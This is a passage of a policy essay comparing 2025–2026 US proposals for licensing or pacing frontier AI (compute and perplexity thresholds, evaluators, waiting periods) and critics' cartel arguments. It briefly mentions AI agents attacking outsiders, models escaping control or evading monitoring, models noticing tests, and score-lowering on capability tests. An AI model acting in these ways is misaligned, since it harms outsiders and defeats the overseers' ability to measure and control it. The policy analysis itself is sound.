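Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill for compulsory government testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have had to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold only Congress could have changed. They would have had to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, and would have faced daily fines for not complying.

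The threshold now looks too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. The bill would therefore not have covered most of that year's models from one of the two leading developers.

### Anthropic's June framework

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. Anthropic's framework sets thresholds for computing power and for revenue or research spending, and it lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

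Each developer would test its models for these risks and publish the results. It would also publish a report on its overall risk at least every six months and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted reports and most capable models, and could publicly disagree with the developer's conclusions. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

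Anthropic offers several options for blocking a model. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found any of four faults:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

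The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying more models until it corrected the fault. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to rely on its own view of the risk.

Amodei's comparison with aircraft is inexact, because the framework is closer to a power of veto than to a requirement for permission. An airliner needs a certificate before it enters service, whereas a developer could release a model unless the agency found one of the four faults. If an evaluator with plenty of time and full access reported that it could not tell whether a model was dangerous, none of those faults would be present and the agency would have no grounds to act.

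### The Frontier Act and Anthropic's October bill

Congress had passed no such law by the autumn. The leading bill was the Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The executive order Trump signed in June asks developers only for voluntary access of up to 30 days before release, as the law firm Cravath (2026) notes.

The bill divides developers into tiers, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and an independent auditor would check every year that they followed it. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation. This tier covers companies that have revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.

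The verifier's job would be harder than the auditor's because the verifier would have to judge whether the plan, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally. A company that promised too little and kept its promise would pass the audit but could fail verification. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop the idea, supports licensing several competing verifiers because they could improve their methods without waiting for a new law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work was inadequate.

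The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Fathom wants the government to have tools for closing gaps earlier. Representative Josh Gottheimer does not think third-party audits are enough and wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers in October, and Politico reported on it on the 16th. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a model could be blocked only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and report any such risk within 72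 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but no other agency could suspend its development or use.

The main difference between the two bills is that the Frontier Act would let the department issue an emergency order, which the company could challenge afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge first. The delay might matter if a group of AI agents were spreading across the internet. But requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for an administration to use the power against a company it disliked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but "weaker" than the Frontier Act.

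Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflected its June framework, but the draft was narrower. It required the risk to be imminent as well as significant, and it no longer listed automated AI research as a source of risk. In June the company had also insisted that Congress leave state law alone unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Mowshowitz therefore doubted that the draft was better than no federal law. After the criticism, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft.

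The law firm Baker Botts also points out that no recently disclosed AI incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The test concerns future risk, so a small incident could in principle justify a block. But the department would have to convince the judge that something far worse was about to happen.

### A licence before selling shares

The October article in Common Dreams proposed a much stricter system. Congress would first put a moratorium on share offerings by frontier developers. It would then pass a law making any such offering conditional on a federal licence, which would require:

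- independent evaluation before each deployment
- a public power to pause training or deployment, whatever the company's contracts say
- insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm the company could cause.

The author also wanted managers and directors to be personally liable if they certified a model as safe without due care. Companies that are already publicly traded, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would need a licence for their frontier work too.

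On this argument, share sales could make a later slowdown harder. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Once pension funds owned its shares, millions of households would also have a stake in its growth. Railways and electric utilities are precedents for requiring government approval to issue securities, and private companies have needed a federal licence to run nuclear plants since 1954.

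However, the connection with the hazard is rather indirect, because a company that stayed private could have the same contracts and equally impatient investors but would apparently need no licence. Anthropic went public on 19 November, before Congress had acted on the idea.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after Politico reported on Anthropic's draft, Amodei asked for considerably more. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

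1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model before training, internal use and release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A public agency or licensed third party would test models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every developer would have to admit them.
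4. **A waiting period.** Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

The fifth principle turns the voluntary if-then commitment into law. UA.News reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, but preferred capability thresholds set by the regulator.

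His position on state law also differed from the October draft. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and wanted companies that complied with it to remain liable for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

The waiting period is the most original of the five principles, and it does not depend on anyone's judgement of how dangerous a model is. It is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before that model helps build another. Even if training took no time, a developer could complete at most about six rounds of self-improvement a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would allow up to 26.

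The rule could still fail in two ways. It would apply only after a large gain in capability, so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements. And outsiders cannot easily see how a company uses a model internally, so enforcement would depend on the embedded evaluators.

The wait would also shorten the American lead over China. If every wait delayed progress by its full length, two 90-day waits would shorten the lead by about six months. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model and Chinese companies would have less to copy.

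### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

Under OpenAI's proposal of the same day, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Altman and Brockman wanted a limit even for a perfectly aligned AI, because an AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

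They proposed to measure capability partly by perplexity, following Pachocki's essay of 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives each one a probability, p, before seeing it. The average of −log p over the text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

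In OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%. Small changes in the score can accompany large changes in ability. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He suggests that developers agree on a limit, based on this score and other measurements, and not pass it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI.

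One advantage of perplexity over a compute threshold is that it also reflects gains in efficiency. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the new model looks weaker under a compute threshold, but its perplexity stays the same.

Pachocki acknowledges several problems with perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. These include gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

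That omission is the first of three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table shows IT之家's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
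| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. This is a decisive objection to using perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Adding other measurements would help only if they were harder to manipulate. The capability tests that Kaplan prefers might have the same weakness, since a developer facing a limit would have a reason to score low on them.

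The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger recent models also scored better on automated tests of misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But Kaplan warns that larger models may also be better at noticing when they are being tested, so the trend is hard to interpret.

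Kaplan would combine measures of a model's general ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would add embedded auditors and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. This would be harder to cheat than a single number but would leave more to the judgement of whoever applied it.

OpenAI has not settled who would enforce its plan. Altman and Brockman wrote that the laboratories should not decide alone how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without an enforcer, their plan is the kind of promise between rivals that supporters of central approval consider unenforceable.

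### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers review | Who is covered | Who must prove what | What can be blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy, under rules from Congress | Plans to deploy a covered model | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developer must comply with testing | Deployment |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | An agency, perhaps through a court | Regular reports and evaluations | Developers above 10^25 FLOP with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Agency must find one of four faults | Deployment; in extreme cases, existing use |
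| Frontier Act (July) | Commerce secretary, with licensed verifiers | Continuing assessment; imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order | Several tiers; verifiers only for companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in three-year spending | Government must find an imminent risk | A company's AI development |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The largest frontier developers | Department must persuade the judge | Release or use |
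| Licence before selling shares (October) | A federal licensing authority | A share offering; each deployment | Frontier developers that sell or have sold shares to the public | Developer must qualify for the licence | Share offering, training and deployment |
| Amodei's principles (November) | An agency, with licensed testers | New training, internal use or release | Companies at or near the frontier | Authority must find unacceptable risk; developer must meet safety standards above a capability threshold | Training, internal use and release |
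| OpenAI's limits (November) | Not settled | Reaching a capability threshold | Developers that adopt the standards | Developer must show sufficient safeguards | Progress beyond the threshold |

Who bears the burden of proof could matter more than which authority decides. Suppose evaluators put the chance of a model escaping human control at between 1% and 20% and cannot narrow the range. Under Anthropic's October draft, the department would probably struggle to prove an imminent risk, and the model would stay in use. Under OpenAI's principles, the developer would have failed to show that its safeguards were sufficient and would have to wait.

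Competition is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer knows most about its own model, and the race gives it an incentive to move ahead when the evidence is unclear. Having to prove safety would also encourage it to invest in better tests. The disadvantage is that safe models would be delayed too, perhaps for a long time if nobody knew how to prove that a model was safe.

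### Why only a few developers

All these proposals single out a few companies, but their reasons are not equally strong. A capability threshold follows most directly from the hazard, since the concern is what the most powerful models might do. Computing power is an imperfect substitute for capability, as Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models show, and it is likely to become a worse one as training becomes more efficient.

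The revenue and spending thresholds are meant instead to spare companies that could not afford to comply. That is a sensible aim, but a developer with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. The Frontier Act's top tier requires both high revenue and high spending, so a company that had spent $15 billion in three years but earned only $4 billion a year would not need a licensed verifier. Anthropic's framework would cover the same company because it requires only one of the two. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer determines how much caution the whole group can sustain, so exempting one careless company could undo much of the benefit of regulating the others.

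Compliance costs may also reduce the number of companies that reach the frontier. If reports, evaluators and security cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1% for one earning $50 billion. Critics suspect that the leading developers would welcome this difference. The safety hazard of competition does not justify it, because theoretical results conflict on whether having fewer developers would make the race safer. Altman and Brockman do not claim that it would, since they want an industry in which many companies can succeed.

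Delays could be a bigger obstacle than fees. Amuse on X compares the problem to bridge inspection in a place where only three firms are qualified and every appointment takes nine months. A new company might run out of money while waiting. The Frontier Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check every year whether there were enough verifiers and whether new ones could enter the market. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding to train and support more evaluators. An agency that reviewed models itself, as Gottheimer wants, would need many of the same scarce experts.

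## The case that approval would protect a cartel

Critics of these plans object to the features that supporters consider essential: a common pace, inspectors inside every company and an authority that can refuse a model. A cartel would need much the same things. The companies asking for them already lead the market, so critics expect the rules to protect those companies from new rivals and from each other, even if the companies' safety warnings are sincere.

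The critics come from different parts of politics and business. The American Conservative published its attack on Amodei in October 2026. That same month, in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks. Alvaro Bedoya, who served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, warned about the effects of a freeze. So did Cohere, while Perplexity, another smaller AI company, urged suspicion of firms that ask for regulation. Together they and their allies make four claims:

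- A freeze would lock in today's ranking of companies.
- The cost of complying would keep new companies out.
- Inspection would expose any company that broke ranks, which is what a cartel needs.
- Slower development would save the leaders money.

These claims are independent of each other, and some are much better supported than others.

### Why companies sometimes want regulation

In September Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replied that the economist George Stigler had addressed this question about 50 years earlier. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit.

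His explanation was that a few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than many customers with little at stake. Suppose a rule adds $1 a year to what each of 100 million customers pays, and five firms share the proceeds equally. Each firm gains $20 million a year and has good reason to lobby, but hardly any customer will fight over a dollar. One favour firms seek is control over who may enter the market. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years.

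Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules often have principled supporters too. In his example, Baptists want bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want this too, because bars compete with them. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers profit from it. According to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), Amodei is both the Baptist and the bootlegger.

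Yandle's example shows how a law can win support, but not whether the law works. Closing the bars might greatly reduce drinking, or it might mostly send drinkers to the bootleggers. A pacing law could similarly fail if customers moved to less careful developers in other countries.

Il Foglio also draws on the idea of raising rivals' costs, in which a company benefits from a rule that makes its own business more expensive because its rivals suffer more. Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators voluntarily, then asked governments to require them of its competitors. Il Foglio sees this as the classic pattern, because the burden becomes an advantage only when competitors must bear it too. But a company that sincerely wanted to be careful without falling behind would do the same, so we can't infer the motive from the pattern alone.

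Stigler's theory also fits a united industry better than a divided one. The New Indian Express reports that a plan for an industry self-regulator was abandoned in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI called Trump and argued that it would entrench the top three developers. The newspaper adds that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. That is a fair point about the present administration, but a future agency might be friendlier.

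The critics have commercial interests too. Cohere and Perplexity compete with the leading developers, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing. Their arguments, like Amodei's, should be judged by what the rule would do.

### What a freeze would lock in

In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy predicted that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, and he estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Bedoya thought that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves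 to a leader or close, which would consolidate the industry.

This argument is sound for a true freeze but much weaker for some other ways of slowing down. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on a capability test and a follower's scores 88. If both gain two points a month, the follower is six months behind.

- **A freeze on training:** the scores stay at 100 and 88 for as long as the freeze lasts.
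- **A general slowdown:** if both gain only one point a month, the difference is still 12 points, but the follower now needs a year to reach the leader's present score.
- **A cap on capability:** if nobody may pass 106 until safety methods improve, the leader gets there in three months and the follower in nine. If the cap lasts that long, the follower catches up completely.

OpenAI's limits and Amodei's fifth principle resemble the cap. A leader held at a cap could no longer win customers with a more capable model and might have to compete on price, which cartels try to avoid. Amodei's waiting period is closer to a general slowdown, unless followers too far behind to trigger it could develop models without slowing down.

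The New Indian Express raises an objection that applies even to a cap. Requiring a certificate for models with a certain capability would freeze the ranking of developers on the day the system began if the leaders could keep selling their existing models while followers waited for certificates. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring existing models to pass the same tests and giving evaluators a deadline.

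People also disagree about how settled the ranking is. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier laboratories and said one overtook another on some benchmark every week. By September Sacks was calling OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. A freeze would harm competition more if Baasch is right, because it would stop a contest that was still open.

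Some economists think AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that tends towards a single supplier, because training a model is expensive while answering one more question is cheap. More users may also bring more data and so better models. Goldstein and Salib reject that conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). If they are right, rules that exclude new companies would destroy competition that could otherwise last.

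Some people who want a freeze have no AI to sell. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, favours a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that AI will not escape human control. But a freeze would have the same effect on smaller companies whoever proposed it.

### One compliance cost and two companies

According to Townhall, large companies can afford audits but start-ups cannot, because much of the cost is fixed, whereas liability for harm grows with what a product does.

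The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. Suppose a law required every covered developer to buy the same service. The two companies below are invented, and each makes a profit of 10% of revenue before the law.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $1 billion |
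| Profit without the law | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Evaluator's fee as a share of revenue | 0.4% | 20% |
| Profit after the fee | $4.8 billion | Loss of $100 million |
| Profit if the law exempts the small company | $4.8 billion | $100 million |
| Profit if each instead pays damages worth 1% of revenue | $4.5 billion | $90 million |

The large company could end up better off. If the small company closed, its customers, who spent $1 billion a year, would need another supplier. Suppose each extra dollar of sales adds 50 cents to the large company's profit. It would recover the fee by winning 40% of that business. With 60% it would gain $100 million a year overall, and with 20% it would lose $100 million. If three large companies paid the fee and divided the business equally, each would lose about $33 million. Raising rivals' costs is therefore most attractive to a company that expects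 to win most of the customers.

The example probably overstates the burden, since a small developer would have fewer models to inspect. Investors also often cover AI companies' losses for years. Anyone trying to reach the frontier already needs billions of dollars for computing, so a fee of this size would rarely be the main obstacle. It could still keep out a company that was struggling to raise money.

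Size thresholds address much of the objection. Townhall predicts that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and start-ups would not. But in most current proposals, a company below the threshold has no duties. Anthropic's June framework could cover the small company in the table, but not a typical start-up.

But thresholds also create a problem for growing companies. With the same 10% profit margin, a company just below that framework's revenue threshold of $500 million earns about $50 million. Just above the threshold, it would pay the fee and lose about $150 million, and it would need $2.5 billion in revenue to earn $50 million again. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this, as would public funding for evaluators.

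Several critics prefer liability to central approval. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic already face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish unpredictable models. The argument about customers does not fit the Hugging Face incident well because, as The New Indian Express points out, the agents attacked outsiders, and customers' choices do not make a developer answerable for that. Liability does cover outsiders, but only after the harm. Liability and approval are also compatible. Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, but his November proposal would keep it.

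### Who would inspect whom

Cartels tend to collapse because each member can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. If members agree to charge $10, for example, each can win customers by quietly offering $9. A reliable way to expose such cheating makes a cartel more stable. The American Conservative argues that embedded evaluators would provide one for AI companies.

The comparison is partly accurate, though evaluators would check safety practices rather than prices. Amodei describes them as the key step for verifying "any pacing commitments", and a commitment on pace limits how good each company's product can become. Developers compete largely on capability, so a private agreement to limit it could harm customers as an agreement on price does. The inspection that makes cooperation possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model would work equally well for an agreement whose real aim was profit.

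Controlling who sees the results would help. An evaluator could tell a public agency whether each developer had followed the rules without revealing the developer's training schedule or next release to rivals. Rivals who learned those details from each other could use them to avoid competing even where safety was not at stake.

Other critics doubt the evaluators' independence. METR, the group Amodei named, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. These ties are a reason to choose other evaluators or let a government assign them, but they are not evidence that METR has softened its findings.

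Pay might be a bigger problem. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that salary would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001. He thinks bank supervision works better because the government requires it and can impose heavy penalties. The New Indian Express adds that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas Anthropic chose and contracted its own evaluators.

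Evaluators could be too lenient with the company that hosts them and too strict with its rivals. Sacks was worried about the second possibility when he objected to the same evaluators policing companies that are not at the frontier. A company that helps set a safety threshold can also influence when a competitor's model passes it, as aicentral observes in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Even honest evaluators could become a bottleneck. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez recalls that the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating firms official status in 1975 and published no criteria for others to obtain it. According to Gomez, there were still only three 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to securities built from risky mortgages. The issuers of those securities paid for the ratings. The Frontier Act's yearly check on the supply of verifiers might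 prevent a similar closed group, but a company that hired its own verifier would still be that verifier's paying customer.

### What a slowdown would save

Training costs are a major reason frontier developers lose money. The American Conservative argues that pacing would let them spend less without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. Suppose two companies split a market equally and each spends $20 billion a year on training. A company that cuts back alone may lose its customers, but if both cut back to $15 billion, each saves $5 billion and they can still split the market equally.

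Developers forming a cartel face the same collective action problem as developers in a dangerous race. Both a cartel and a safety agreement give customers weaker models, and four customers have sued developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. But a safety agreement also makes the public safer if the slowdown prevents accidents. The companies save the same amount in both cases, so their savings are not evidence about the risk.

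Saving money would be an understandable motive. Townhall puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion and expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026. But Anthropic now has less need to save, since Karpf reports that it has had two profitable quarters in a row. It also could not quickly save much on computing, because most of its commitments are reportedly non-cancellable.

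The stock market offers a little evidence. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's November essay. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much. They may have thought it would weaken competition, but they may equally have doubted that Congress would pass it, and share prices move for many reasons in a single day.

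The critics also disagree about whether a developer can profit from slowing down alone. Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without permission, because more reliable models were "simply good business". If so, each could profit by slowing down alone and neither would need a cartel. The American Conservative's argument depends on slowing down being profitable only when rivals do it too, which is also what OpenAI said about its own pause in September.

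### Three historical parallels

**The Swope Plan and the National Recovery Administration.** In 1931, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations coordinate each industry under federal supervision. His plan covered companies with at least 50 employees, which The American Conservative calls the "frontier" threshold of its time. The article describes the plan as a source of the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which President Roosevelt set up in 1933. Under the NRA, trade associations drafted codes for their industries. Once the president approved a code, it was binding and protected from antitrust law. Many codes limited output or price cuts. In 1934, a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large firms had used codes to disadvantage small ones.

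Some historians regard the NRA as more than a business cartel. In *The New Deal and the Problem of Monopoly* (1966), Ellis Hawley described a struggle between business leaders who wanted protection from competition, reformers who wanted national planning, and others who wanted to restore competitive markets. The NRA's codes also set minimum wages and maximum hours. Still, its supporters saw price-cutting itself as the problem, whereas Amodei and Altman say they want to prevent accidents and loss of control.

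The NRA is most relevant to plans in which companies write their own rules. The White House accord, under which developers meet regularly to set standards, resembles the NRA more than an independent agency would. The NRA's history is also a reason not to rely on thresholds alone. A clothing firm too small to be covered by Swope's plan could still make the same shirts as a large one, but an AI company below the thresholds may be unable to build anything comparable to a frontier model.

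American railways in the nineteenth century repeatedly agreed on rates and then undercut each other with secret rebates to large customers. The American Conservative argues that the railways lobbied for published rates because publication exposed those that broke the agreements, and that Amodei wants to open AI developers' books for the same reason. The historian Gabriel Kolko made a broader version of the railway argument in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), arguing that railway leaders were important supporters of federal regulation after their private agreements had failed.

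Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, instead treats the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 as a curb on railway power, since it required reasonable charges and banned discriminatory rates. The act also banned pooling, in which railways divided traffic or revenue among themselves, and such a ban would be surprising in a law written for a cartel. Another historian, Albro Martin, argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that regulators later kept rates so low that they starved the railways of investment. If Kolko and Martin are both partly right, railways helped create a system they could not later control.

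Openness can help both a cartel and a regulator. Published rates helped railway cartels catch members that undercut the others, and helped regulators catch railways that overcharged farmers. The 1887 act therefore combined publication with a ban on pooling. A law pacing AI development could similarly combine inspection with a ban on private agreements about price, customers or release dates.

Congress passed the 1906 meat inspection law after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), from the partisan newsletter Malone News, points out that the large packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it helped them regain European markets that had restricted American meat. The dispute in 1906 was largely over who would pay for inspection, and the packers succeeded in keeping the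 cost on the Treasury. The newsletter cites the economist Patrick Newman, who concludes that the big packers kept free inspection and extended federal requirements to their smaller competitors.

Other scholars describe more conflict. In *Pure Food* (1989), the historian James Harvey Young recounted how the packers and their allies in the House fought the stricter Senate bill, while President Theodore Roosevelt used his investigators' report on the plants to pressure them. The economist Gary Libecap (1992) traced the 1891 law partly to small local slaughterhouses. They were losing business to the large Chicago packers' refrigerated beef and used a safety scare against it, claiming that it came from diseased cattle.

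The parallel is also weaker because Congress paid for the inspectors. A small plant had to meet the sanitary rules, which could be expensive, but it did not pay for inspection, whereas the developer would pay the fee in the worked example. And the packers profited from inspection partly because foreign buyers trusted it. The same rule can benefit companies and protect the public if the inspection is good enough to deserve that trust.

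### What a cartel would ask for

The proposals contain some things that a cartel would want and others that it would try to avoid.

| Feature | What a cartel would want | What the AI proposals contain |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and customers | An agreement to fix or divide them | Nothing |
| New rivals | Rules that bind them or keep them out | Exemptions for companies below thresholds |
| Pace of improvement | A joint limit | Joint limits in Amodei's and OpenAI's plans |
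| Inspection | Reliable detection of cheating | Embedded evaluators |
| Antitrust law | Protection from it | A narrow waiver in Amodei's September plan |
| Final decision | Control by the members | An agency, court or licensed evaluator in most plans; unsettled in OpenAI's |
| Members' failings | Secrecy | Published risk reports and evaluators who may disagree in public |
| Members' own products | Freedom to keep selling them | Power to block new models and, in Anthropic's June framework, restrict existing ones |

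The first two rows are the best evidence against a cartel in the strict sense. A group that wanted to raise prices would not normally leave out an agreement on price, or exempt the small companies most likely to undercut it. Amodei's June proposal also limited the government's power to four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism. A cartel would have little reason to want an agency that could take its members' models off the market.

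The waiver is harder to defend. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

But someone can oppose the waiver and still want approval by a public authority. Another of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption and called for regulating AI in advance, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* also favours regulation in advance, as a remedy for the power of a few large companies. Karpf, who thinks that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, wants tougher government enforcement. Gomez told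 an investment summit in September that the risks were real and that the public and governments, in consultation with industry, should lead in dealing with them (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). These critics mainly object to letting the leading companies write the rules.

Capture could also produce a rule that is too weak. Anthropic's October draft would have placed few burdens on new companies, but it would have overridden state laws and set a high standard for blocking a model. Those provisions would have protected the leading companies from regulators whatever the size threshold.

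## The case for a single project, and the case for a ban

Central approval would leave several developers, each still wanting to be first with the next approved model. Some people who agree that competition is a safety hazard therefore think approval is too weak. One group would move frontier development into a single project with no rivals. Another would ban the most powerful AI. The two plans overlap, because a single project ends the race only if governments stop everyone else from building the same thing.

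### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

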